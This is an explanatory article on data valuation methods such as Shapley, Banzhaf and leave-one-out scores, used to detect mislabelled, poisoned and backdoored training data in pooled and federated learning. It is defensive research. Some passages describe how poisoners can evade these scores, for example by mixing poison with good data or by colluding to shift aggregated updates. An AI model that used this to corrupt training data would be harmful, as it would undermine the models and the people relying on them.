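# Data valuation as a defence against poisoned and low-quality training data

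## How a contribution to training is scored

Data valuation is a branch of machine-learning research that scores how much a piece of training data, or the party that supplied it, helped or harmed the finished model. Companies, hospitals or individuals who build a model together want to use these scores to divide the money it earns. Whoever runs the training wants to find wrong or hostile contributions, and it seems natural to look among the lowest scores. The early papers mostly started from payment and treated finding bad data as a further application. It is unclear whether one score can serve both purposes, and problems arise with as few as three contributors.

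A model can be treated as a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the model on examples, measures its error on them (the loss), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each parameter. A contributor affects the result by supplying examples or, in some arrangements, the parameter shifts themselves.

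### Pooled and federated training

In pooled training, contributors give their examples to one organiser, who trains a model on all of them. The contributors may be crowd workers who label photographs for a fee, or patients who share health data. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) describes a data market, then being built with one of the largest hospitals in the US, where patients submit part of their medical records and analysts pay to train models on them. The organiser of a pooled dataset can at least inspect the examples directly.

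Federated learning removes that option because the contributors, or clients, keep their data local while a server coordinates the training in rounds. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps of one round. The server sends the current global model to selected clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back the changed parameters or the gradients. The server then combines these into a new global model, and the next round starts.

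Federated averaging, the standard way to combine clients' model updates, weights each client by the number of examples it holds. A client with 3,000 of the 10,000 examples in a round gets 30 percent of the weight. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) cites MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project among competing pharmaceutical companies, as a real case where partners need a fair account of what each contributed.

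Federated learning keeps participants' data private, which makes their contributions harder to score. The server has only their updates and perhaps some test examples of its own, though Soltani and colleagues call the assumption that it holds test data "strong and impracticable in many scenarios".

### What can be wrong with a contribution

Low-quality contributions are wrong, noisy or useless, but not deliberately so. An annotator may get tired, a sensor may drift, or a hospital may serve an unusual population. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) scored 22 British health centres by how much their patient records helped a model predict colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative score. They hypothesised that its patients differed from the rest. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and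 healthy patients did not differ significantly.

Poisoning is deliberate, and in its simplest form it aims to make the model less accurate. Pejo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A data poisoner tampers with its own examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and then trains or submits as usual. A model poisoner alters the update before sending it to the server, which is possible only where contributors send updates. Ghorbani and Zou remark that mislabelling can be a simple poisoning method, so an attacker and a careless annotator may submit nearly the same data. Whether the mislabelling was deliberate hardly matters for a defence that aims only to protect accuracy, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to ban a contributor.

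A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning that leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labelled as speed limit signs. A model trained on them may read ordinary signs as well as before but misread every stop sign with the sticker. Because accuracy on ordinary test photographs barely changes, a score based on that accuracy barely reflects the harm the added photographs do.

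### Utility, removal and joining orders

Nearly every score starts from a utility v(S), the quality of a model trained on the contributions of a group S. Quality is usually measured by accuracy on a validation set, which consists of trusted examples that the organiser keeps out of training. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives both accuracy and the negative of the loss as options. Ghorbani and Zou stress that a contribution's value depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and the performance measure. A contribution can therefore be called harmful only to a particular model, as measured on a particular validation set.

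The marginal contribution of contributor i to a group S is the change in utility when i joins, v(S with i) − v(S). Scores differ mainly in which groups they are computed over.

The leave-one-out score measures what contributor i adds to one group only, all the other contributors. It is v(everyone) − v(everyone except i), and computing it requires training one extra model per contributor. Its known weakness is redundant data. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) gives the example of a training set that holds an exact copy of some data point. Removing either one makes no difference while the other remains, so both score zero even if the point is useful. Redundancy can also hide harmful data. If two contributors submit the same bad labels, and either batch alone is enough to do all the damage, removing one batch changes nothing and both contributors score zero.

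The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, considers every group. Jia and colleagues offer the most useful picture of it. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time in random order, with each credited for the change in utility at the moment of arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n contributors making up the set N, the formula is

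$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where |S| is the size of the group S. The fraction is simply the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Researchers favour this formula because it is the only one that satisfies four axioms together, given a utility of zero for the empty group:

- Efficiency: the scores of all contributors add up to the utility of the full group.
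- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group receive the same score.
- Null player: a contributor who changes the utility of no group receives zero.
- Linearity: if the utility is the sum of two measures, each contributor's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

The efficiency axiom makes the Shapley value a division of the total value among contributors, but it is the hardest axiom to justify when the task is to find bad data. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) notes that such a search uses only the order of the scores, so their total doesn't matter. The scores that satisfy the other axioms, with efficiency dropped, are called semivalues. They include leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's marginal contributions to all groups of the others, weighting each group equally.

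The number of groups doubles with each new contributor, so nobody computes the exact Shapley value by retraining when there are more than a handful of contributors. Soltani and colleagues describe a shortcut for federated learning, the federated Shapley value, which dates from 2020. In each round, the server calculates each client's value by mixing the updates it already holds from different groups and testing each mixture, with no new training. It then adds up each client's values over the rounds. A client that the server did not select gets zero for that round, so two clients with identical data can finish with different totals.

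The value of v also varies between training runs. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data gives a slightly different accuracy each time. Wang and Jia computed scores for 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, of which five had wrong labels, and repeated the calculation five times with different random seeds. The rank correlation between runs, which would be 1 if the rankings agreed perfectly, was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. These are scores of single images, which have a tiny effect on a neural network, and a contributor with thousands of examples should stand out better from the noise. Even so, a low score from one training run is weak evidence against any contributor.

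### Three contributors

Let A and B be honest contributors, and let C be one whose labels are mostly wrong. The organiser trains a model on every possible group and measures its accuracy:

| Group | nobody | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

There are six joining orders. C joins first in two of them and raises accuracy from 0 to 0.20. In two more it joins second, after A or B, and lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.50. In the last two it joins third and lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.72. C's credits sum to 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, an average of about 0.007 over the six orders. The same calculation gives A and B 2.14 / 6 each, or about 0.357.

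| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Shapley value | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.007 | 0.72 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.36 |

C's Shapley value is slightly positive, even though the model would be right 80 percent of the time without C, instead of 72. The Shapley value divides the 0.72 accuracy that the three contributors achieved together, and C gets some credit for the orders in which it came first, when even poor labels beat having none. The leave-one-out score measures only the effect of removing C now, and it is negative because accuracy would rise. An organiser who throws out everyone with a negative score would keep C under the Shapley value and drop it under leave-one-out.

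C's positive sign also depends on setting the accuracy with no contributors to 0. A model that guesses among ten equally common classes is right about 10 percent of the time. If the accuracy with no contributors is set to 0.10 instead, each contributor's Shapley value falls by a third of 0.10, which takes C to about −0.027. The order of the three contributors and the gaps between them don't change, so the ranking is more informative than the sign, at least in this case.

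A theorem in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) supports this. It covers datasets that mix clean and bad contributions, where replacing a bad one with a clean one never lowers the utility. The clean contributions are then the best possible group of their size, and picking the highest Shapley values finds them. The example meets this condition, so an organiser who knew that exactly two contributors were clean would correctly choose A and B, but that number is hard to know.

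Outside such conditions, the ranking can also fail. The same paper describes two situations with three clients and a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In the first, each client holds data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold the same data from two of the sources, and client 3 holds data from the third. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both situations. If a server can select only two clients, any pair gives an accuracy of 2/3 in the first situation. In the second, clients 1 and 3 give an accuracy of 1, while clients 1 and 2 give only 2/3. The server cannot determine from the Shapley values alone which situation it is in. The paper also proves that, with no restriction on the utility, a test that compares two groups by Shapley values alone performs no better than guessing in the worst case.

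### Scores without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so much of the practical work uses substitutes for it. These fall roughly into three groups, which differ in what the server has to hold.

Influence and gradient scores estimate the effect of a training example without retraining the model. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example were missing. It usually needs the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers it unsuitable for direct use in federated learning, because clients would have to supply Hessian calculations that are hard to verify. Gradient alignment needs less computation. If g is the gradient on a training example, h the gradient on the validation set and η the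 size of the training step, then a step on that example lowers the validation loss by roughly η times the dot product of g and h. The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when the step would tend to raise the validation loss. A method called TracIn adds up these products over the training run. Tang and colleagues adapt it to score clients by replacing g with the client's whole update, scaled to a standard length so that a client cannot raise its score by sending a larger update.

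*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) showed that an idealised form of TracIn is a Shapley value if each training step is treated as a separate game and the change in loss is approximated as linear. Under that approximation, an example adds the same amount to any group it joins, so the order of joining doesn't matter. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, the linear estimate of the loss change was generally within 10 percent of the actual change. In the Pile, a large and already curated collection of text, about 16 percent of the data scored as harmful. The approximation ignores interactions within a step, so two copies of one example in the same batch both receive full credit. The organiser also needs the validation data before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024)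 highlights.

A server with no validation data can compare the updates with one another. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. One scheme that Pejo and colleagues examine compares each client's update with the combined update, smooths the result over the rounds, and gives higher scores to clients that keep agreeing with the whole. This takes little computation, but the combined update includes whatever the attackers sent, so enough attackers acting together will shift it in their direction. It is also unclear whether agreement deserves a high score. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023) gives a client zero on this part of its score if its gradient closely matches those of the others, because it brings no new direction. FoolsGold, a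 defence in Soltani and colleagues' survey, treats clients that keep sending similar gradients as unreliable, because the similarity may be a sign of collusion.

Distance scores compare datasets directly, without training a model. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to rearrange one dataset so that it matches another, counting differences in labels as well as in features. The paper proves, under some smoothness assumptions, that a model's validation loss is at most its training loss plus a multiple of this distance plus an error term. An example's score comes from how fast the distance would shrink or grow if that example were given more weight. *LAVA* tests the method on mislabelled, poisoned and backdoored data, among other kinds. *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023)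 extends the idea to clients who will not show their data. The client and the server exchange artificial intermediate datasets and add up the distances between them. If the server has no validation set, the method uses a kind of average of the clients' own data instead, so bad data can shift the reference too. The method also assumes benign clients, which is a large assumption for a defence, because each client calculates and reports part of its own distance. Nor can a distance between datasets detect a client that holds good data but tampers with the update afterwards.

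Judging clients one by one may be the wrong approach, because two datasets that each look far from the target can complement each other. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) reports an experiment with three clients whose data differed in distribution. Once the model had converged, its performance closely followed the distance between the validation set and the clients' combined data.

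### From score to defence

Pejo and colleagues contrast these scores with misbehaviour detection, which sorts clients into honest and malicious. Contribution scores are continuous, and they offer no protection until organisers attach one of three consequences to them.

They can exclude the contributor. Soltani and colleagues describe a rule called Reject on Negative Influence, in which the server compares performance with and without a client's model and discards the model if the difference falls below a threshold. This is leave-one-out with a cut-off. In the example above, a leave-one-out cut-off at zero removes C and brings accuracy back to 0.80, while the same cut-off on the Shapley value keeps C. Exclusion is the only consequence that prevents the harm entirely, but it also does the most damage when the score is wrong, because an honest contributor loses its place and the model loses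 that contributor's data.

One option is to give a low-scoring contributor less weight. In every round, Tang and colleagues set a client's share in the average to its smoothed score divided by the sum of all the scores. Scoring mistakes do less harm this way, but a poisoned update with a reduced weight still enters the model. Tang and colleagues also scale the scores within each round so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, however close together they were. One client therefore scores 0 even if all of them are honest. Smoothing the scores over rounds reduces this effect, unless the same client comes last each time.

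Or they can pay the contributor less, which is the use Jia and colleagues had in mind for the hospital's patients. Whether such payments are fair is a separate dispute. Lower pay defends against bad data only through incentives. A careless labeller who earns little may take more trouble next time, but somebody who wants the model to fail probably won't mind. If the three contributors in the example divide $1,000 by Shapley value, A and B receive about $495 each and C about $9. C's data is still used, so the buyer gets a model that is right 72 percent of the time, eight percentage points worse than one trained on only A's and B's data.

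## Finding mislabelled examples in a pooled dataset

Wrong labels in a pooled dataset are the easiest case for valuation. The organiser holds every example, can retrain the model at will, and can check a doubtful label by inspecting the example. The method is also easy to test. A researcher takes a clean dataset, flips some labels and checks whether the flipped examples get the lowest scores. Most of the evidence that valuation works as a filter comes from such tests.

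### The first label-flip tests

Ghorbani and Zou ran three such tests in 2019, each with a different model.

| Data | Examples | Flipped labels | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, spam or not | 3,000 | 600 | naive Bayes |
| Photographs of five kinds of flower | 1,000 | 100 | logistic regression |
| Pictures of T-shirts and shirts | 1,000 | 100 | small neural network |

They estimated the Shapley values by sampling. Their program shuffles the examples, adds them one at a time, retrains the model after each addition and credits the new example with the change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples. Once accuracy is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, the program gives all remaining examples zero credit for that shuffle. Each example's score is its average credit over many shuffles.

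Ghorbani and Zou then inspected the labels from the lowest score upwards. Inspecting 20 percent of the emails at random would find about 20 percent of the wrong labels, while a perfect ranking would put all 600 wrong labels in the first 20 percent. The Shapley ranking needed the fewest inspections on all three datasets, though they published the results as curves, without exact fractions. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well with logistic regression, but with the other two models it was about as useful as inspecting at random.

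In the same paper, Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion from Google image search, expecting some to be wrong or irrelevant. They valued each picture by how much it helped a model recognise lesions in specialists' photographs, then deleted those with negative values, weighted the rest by value and retrained. Accuracy on held-out specialist photographs rose from 29.6 to 37.8 percent. This test is more convincing than one with flipped labels because nobody planted the errors. But the experiment combined deletion with weighting, so it doesn't separate their effects. The search results also differed in style from the specialists' photographs, so some of the gain may come from favouring pictures that resemble the target photographs.

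### Eleven methods on the same data

In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven valuation methods on nine datasets of tables, text and images. They took 1,000 training examples from each dataset, flipped 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent of the labels, and repeated each experiment 50 times, mostly with logistic regression. They then used a clustering algorithm to split the examples into two groups by score and treated the lower-scoring group as mislabelled. This way the organiser doesn't need to know beforehand how many labels are wrong.

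The measure of success was the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged examples that are really mislabelled and recall R is the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset, with 20 percent of labels flipped, Data-OOB scored 0.65 and KNN Shapley came second with 0.53. Random scores got 0.29, which is about what flagging a random half of the data would give, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.5.

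Data-OOB's F1 of 0.65 is good for filtering data but worrying if flags determine contributors' pay. If precision and recall were equal, it would flag 200 of the 1,000 examples, 130 rightly and 70 wrongly. An organiser who rechecks the flagged labels would lose a little time on those 70, but cutting pay for every flag would penalise contributors for correct labels.

Data-OOB trains many models, each on a random sample of the data, and scores an example by how often the models trained without it predict its given label. (OOB stands for "out of bag", meaning outside the sample.) This score does not measure the example's marginal contribution. KNN Shapley computes exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training examples. It uses a formula that requires no retraining, so it is among the fastest methods.

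Jiang and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs instead of flipping labels, and tested whether each method could identify the most helpful and most harmful data. The table compares the results with those of random scores, and "no better" includes results that were worse than random.

| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy inputs | Most helpful data | Most harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |
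| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, KNN Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| DVRL | better | no better | better | much better |
| LAVA | no better | much better | better | better |
| AME | no better | no better | much better | better |
| Leave-one-out, influence function, Data Banzhaf | no better | no better | better | better |
| Volume-based Shapley | no better | no better | no better | no better |

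Beta Shapley changes how much weight groups of different sizes get. DVRL trains a second model to choose useful examples, AME estimates each example's average effect using random groups, and volume-based Shapley does not use the labels.

Data-OOB, the best filter in the table, is no better than random at finding the most helpful data, so an organiser who used it to set pay would have little idea whom to pay most. The Shapley methods are decent at both filtering and finding helpful data. LAVA, the distance-based score, was near random at finding wrong labels, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a default setting that makes it sensitive to the inputs.

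Two cautions apply to the comparison. Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, two of the benchmark's four authors, also invented Data-OOB, although the code is public and anyone can rerun it. The methods also received unequal amounts of computing. Data Banzhaf scored 1,000 examples using 1,000 trained models, whereas Data Shapley could use up to 10,000 shuffles, with many retrainings in each. The Banzhaf value's poor results may be due more to limited computing than to its formula.

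### Errors that people really make

Real annotators make the same mistake on the same kind of example rather than flipping labels at random. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) argues that errors from imperfect labelling rules are closer to those of many less knowledgeable annotators than random flips are. It uses 19 datasets of tables and text with such errors, including one in which half of the labels are wrong. These errors should also be harder to find than random flips. If a rule marks every message with the word "free" as spam, a model trained on those labels will learn the rule and predict the same wrong labels, so they won't stand out as errors.

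Tests on real labelling errors suggest that detectors can miss many of them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) covers detectors from outside data valuation. One of its datasets is a version of CIFAR-10N, which has labels from human annotators, 9 percent of them wrong. Detection by average training loss missed about 26 percent of the wrong labels in that dataset and 36 percent in Food-101N, a collection of food photographs with 18.5 percent wrong labels.

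Researchers still flip labels to test valuation methods on newer models. *For-Value* (2025) tests a method for models that handle both images and text, using photographs of cats and dogs with half of the labels swapped. With only two classes, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, so any success must come from the 200 trusted images that the method uses for comparison.

A score can also rank mislabelled examples above correctly labelled ones. *CAVA* (2026) studies complementary labels, where the annotator names a class that the picture does *not* belong to, which is quicker than finding the right one. For a photograph of a cat, "dog" is a valid label and "cat" is an error. Suppose there are ten classes and 15 percent of the labels are errors. If the valid labels are spread evenly over the nine other classes, each appears about 9.4 percent of the time, so "cat" is the most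 common label for cats. Models trained on these labels will predict "cat", and Data-OOB gives its highest scores to the errors because it rewards agreement with the models.

The reversal begins when the error rate passes one divided by the number of classes, here 10 percent. *CAVA* measures detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid example outranks a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Above that error rate, Data-OOB's AUC fell almost to 0. An organiser who sees only the scores can't tell a reversed ranking from a normal one, but checking a few dozen labels from each end of the ranking would reveal the reversal. The same thing could presumably happen with ordinary labels if annotators who all made the same mistake outnumbered the others on one kind of picture.

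A wrong label does not always harm the model. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels from harmful ones by using two utilities. When the utility rewards the share of neighbours with the right label, the lowest-valued points tend to be mislabelled, whether or not they change predictions. When it counts only whether the final prediction is right, the lowest-valued points tend to be those that change predictions, and removing them improves accuracy more. The second kind of utility is better for a defender who wants a better model, but one who wants to identify a careless annotator needs the first, because the annotator's errors are evidence of carelessness even when they do no damage.

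The most useful evidence from real labels comes from chatbot training. Labellers pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and then guides the chatbot's training. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on 15,000 such comparisons from Anthropic's public data. One test changed 6.56 percent of the choices to favour the longer answer, and another changed 4.17 percent to favour the more flattering one. Influence scores detected the changed choices with AUCs of 0.8 and 0.711, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6.

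They then left the original choices unchanged and asked people to review the 100 with the worst scores. Of these, 47 were wrong, 38 were right and 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100, 13 were wrong. An organiser with a budget for rechecking labels would therefore find more than three times as many errors by following the scores as by checking at random. Fining labellers based on the same list would be wrong in at least 38 of the 100 cases.

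The results also depended heavily on the validation set. To find the bias towards long answers, Min and colleagues built a validation set in which the preferred answers were both helpful and short. As few as 50 such comparisons were enough. With a validation set from a different collection, the AUC was only 0.62.

### Scoring the annotator instead of the example

A company that buys labels needs to know which annotators to keep, but nearly all data valuation experiments so far score single examples rather than annotators.

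In principle, careless annotators should be easier to detect than individual wrong labels, because errors in the scores average out over many labels. Suppose a detector flags 60 percent of wrong labels and 10 percent of right ones. A careful annotator who gets 5 percent wrong will have about 12.5 percent of their labels flagged, and a careless one who gets 30 percent wrong will have 25 percent flagged. Over 1,000 labels each, that is about 125 flags against 250, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Over 20 labels each, it is two or three flags against five, and chance could easily reverse the order. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are equally likely for every annotator, but an annotator who is given all the blurry photographs will get more of them.

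*Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) is one of the few direct tests. It divides CIFAR-10 among five simulated annotators with 10,000 images each. A smaller test has three annotators who label around ten images per class, with labels corrupted at rates of zero, one third and two thirds. For comparison, the paper scores each annotator by averaging LAVA's scores for their examples. It attributes the weaker results of such methods to valuing examples one at a time. In the smaller test, noisy averages may also contribute, because each annotator labels so few images.

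*WeShap* (2024) scores labelling functions, which are simple rules that each vote on an example's label or abstain. The majority vote decides the label, so each rule's Shapley value depends only on how many rules voted correctly and incorrectly on each validation example, and can be computed without retraining. The same calculation would work for people who all label the same items, though the paper applies it to rules.

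Min and colleagues simulated two labellers, an expert called Alice who can label only a small validation set and a non-expert called Bob who labels 8,218 pairs of answers. They computed which of Bob's choices most hurt the reward model's performance on Alice's set and used the results to adjust his priorities. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percent. Coaching a labeller in this way seems a better use of an uncertain score than dismissing him. Min and colleagues call for further experiments with multiple labellers and with real people.

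The 22 British health centres that Ghorbani and Zou scored are real suppliers, but nobody knows which of them, if any, supplied bad data. Their ranks can still be compared across models, and they often differ. For ten kinds of cancer, Ghorbani and Zou ranked the centres under three models. The rank correlation between logistic regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) averaged about 0.52. Between logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour model it averaged 0.32, and for one cancer it was −0.17. A centre near the bottom under one model may therefore be near the top under another, so a low rank under one model is a poor basis for excluding a centre.

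### Different situations with the same Shapley values

The flip tests mostly succeed, which seems to contradict the worst-case proof in Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on data selection. Their three-client example shows how both can be true.

In the first situation each client has a source of its own. In the second, clients 1 and 2 share sources A and B, and client 3 has C. The accuracies are:

| Group | nobody | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
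|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Second situation | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first situation, every client adds 1/3 whenever it joins, so its Shapley value is 1/3. In the second, client 1 adds 2/3 in the three of six orders where it joins before client 2, and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is again 1/3. Client 2's is the same by symmetry. Client 3 always adds 1/3, so its value is also 1/3.

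Every client's Banzhaf value is also 1/3 in both situations. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two, because clients 1 and 2 get zero in the second, but the scores fail to distinguish other pairs of situations. Wang and colleagues extend their result to both Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores.

The general reason is that n contributors form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, each with its own utility, but have only n Shapley values. Three clients have seven group utilities and three Shapley values, while 20 contributors have more than a million group utilities and only 20 Shapley values. Many different utility functions therefore give the same scores. Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of scores and any two datasets S₁ and S₂, there is a utility function with exactly those scores that makes S₁ at least as good as S₂, and another with the same scores that makes S₂ better.

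From there it is a short step to guessing. Take any test that looks only at the Shapley values and declares S₂ better with some probability p. Because the scores are the same under both utilities, p is the same too. Where S₂ really is better, the test is right with probability p. Where it isn't, the test is right with probability 1 − p. The true positive rate and the true negative rate, each taken over the worst possible utility, therefore satisfy

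$$\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, which already reaches the limit.

This is a worst case over every conceivable utility, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that the result therefore need not carry over to real machine learning, where the utility always comes from a model and data. They seem right, and the flip tests support them. But they also find that the problem does occur when the utility is validation accuracy, for much the same reason as in the three-client example. Accuracy averages over many kinds of validation example, and two training examples with equal Shapley values may help with the same kind or with different kinds. Picking the examples with the highest values can therefore fill the dataset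 with duplicates or with examples of a single class.

Wang and colleagues compared the examples with the highest Shapley values against 50,000 random selections of the same size. When no labels had been flipped, the Shapley selection was either worse than the average random selection or only slightly better, and far worse than the best one. Tian and colleagues also found cases where Shapley selection did worse than random selection. So an organiser who routinely drops the lowest-scoring fifth of a pool may do little better than dropping contributors at random when nothing is wrong with the data.

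### When the ranking does find the bad data

The positive result of Wang and colleagues rests on the condition that swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the utility. To see why this is enough, take any clean example j and any bad example i, and subtract the Shapley value of i from that of j. The terms pair up, which leaves

$$\phi_j-\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr].$$

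The condition makes every bracket zero or positive, so no clean example scores below a bad one. No other group of the same size has higher utility than the clean set, because swapping a group's bad members for the missing clean ones, one at a time, never lowers its utility.

The same subtraction works for exact Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores. If flipped labels meet the condition, the near-random results of both methods in OpenDataVal must have another cause. The likely causes are random noise in the estimates and tied scores, since removing one example from a thousand often changes no predictions.

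Wang and colleagues found that Shapley selection improved as they flipped more labels. With a high share of flips, it came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random selections. They judged the selected data on the same validation set that they had used to compute the scores, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend when they added wrong labels to text datasets and fine-tuned a language model on them. They attribute it to corrupted examples being consistently bad, whichever other examples they are combined with.

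In practice, scattered mistakes by a tired annotator probably come close to meeting this condition, as do the crudest attacks, where somebody swaps labels at random to make the model worse. The condition soon becomes doubtful as poisoning departs from these cases.

One problem is bias shared by the training and validation labels. If the labellers who prefer long answers also labelled the validation set, their biased choices will raise the measured utility, and replacing those choices with unbiased ones will lower it. Min and colleagues avoided this only by building a validation set that targeted the particular bias they were looking for, and an organiser has to suspect a bias before doing the same.

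An attacker can also violate the condition by mixing poison with good data. The theorem applies to whole contributors as well as to single examples, but contributors differ in size. A supplier of 10,000 photographs, 300 of them poisoned, may well improve accuracy more than an honest supplier of 50. Replacing the first supplier with the second would then make the model worse by the organiser's measure, so the poisoner deserves the higher score. Scoring the photographs one by one could still catch the 300 if they lower accuracy.

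Backdoors mostly don't lower accuracy, but a score that isn't based on accuracy may still find them. In tests within OpenDataVal, *KAIROS* (2025) found LAVA about as good as its own new method at detecting poisoned images, even though LAVA had been near random on flipped labels. A method's success at finding wrong labels therefore predicts little about its success against an attack, and vice versa. Jiang and colleagues warn that data providers may duplicate, transform or maliciously modify their data for profit, and that most existing methods are not designed to handle this.

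Correct data can also rank low. A hospital with correct records of unusual patients may lower accuracy on the validation set more than a hospital with a few wrong records does. The ranking then puts the hospital with correct records last.

### Predicting whether to trust the ranking

An organiser can't check the swap condition directly, because that would require knowing which examples are bad. Wang and colleagues offer an indirect check. They consider utilities of the form

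$$v(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr),$$

where each contributor has a fixed weight and f never decreases. More total weight never makes the model worse, and the order of the weights is all that matters. For these utilities the Shapley ranking picks the best group of *every* size, so the organiser no longer needs the number of clean contributors.

The second three-client situation cannot have this form. Client 2 would need a larger weight than client 3 because it does better alone, but client 3 would need the larger weight because clients 1 and 3 together beat clients 1 and 2 together. Wrong labels fit the form better, at least in simple models. In a kernel classifier, each training example contributes to the prediction for a new case by an amount that depends on how similar the two are. For a single validation example, flipping a training example's label only reverses the sign of that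 training example's weight.

Wang and colleagues check how closely the actual utility fits this form. Estimating Shapley values by retraining already produces thousands of groups with known utilities, so they train a small neural network on these groups and their utilities. The network can represent only functions of the required form, and they measure its squared error on other groups. Dividing this error by the variance of the utility gives a residual that is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for predictions no better than always guessing the average utility. A low residual suggests that the ranking will work.

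Wang and colleagues tested the check on 200 noisy copies of each dataset, with between 0 and 50 percent of the labels flipped, and selected 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the examples. Lower residuals went with better selections. High residuals were less informative, because the ranking sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. They are less sure about comparing residuals across domains, so a threshold that suits emails may not suit X-rays.

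The residual of the fit can be bounded by measuring how much the utility changes when the dataset changes slightly. One group is a random half of the data, and a second is made from it by changing each example's membership with probability (1 − ρ)/2. If c is the correlation between the utilities of the two groups, the best possible residual is at most (1 − c)/(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.8, one membership in ten changes on average, and a correlation of 0.9 would guarantee a residual of at most 0.28, which still allows a fair amount of error. The other drawback is the amount of computation required. The experiments reused 40,000 utility samples, which is feasible for logistic regression but not for a large language model.

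Tian and colleagues attack the cause instead. They keep a separate Shapley value for each validation example, which takes almost no extra time because the overall accuracy is the average of those single results anyway. Their method, NASH, then builds up a group M one example at a time so as to maximise

$$\sum_{v}-\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(u_v)\Bigr),$$

where u_v is 1 if the model gets validation example v right and 0 if not, φᵢ(u_v) is training example i's Shapley value for that result, and λ is a positive constant. The exponential gives diminishing returns, so help with a validation example that the group already handles well counts for less than help with a neglected one. Wrong labels still score badly, because they tend to hurt on nearly every validation example. In the tests of Tian and colleagues NASH beat plain Data Shapley on clean and noisy data alike, and choosing 10,000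 of 20,000 examples took under a minute once the Shapley values were ready.

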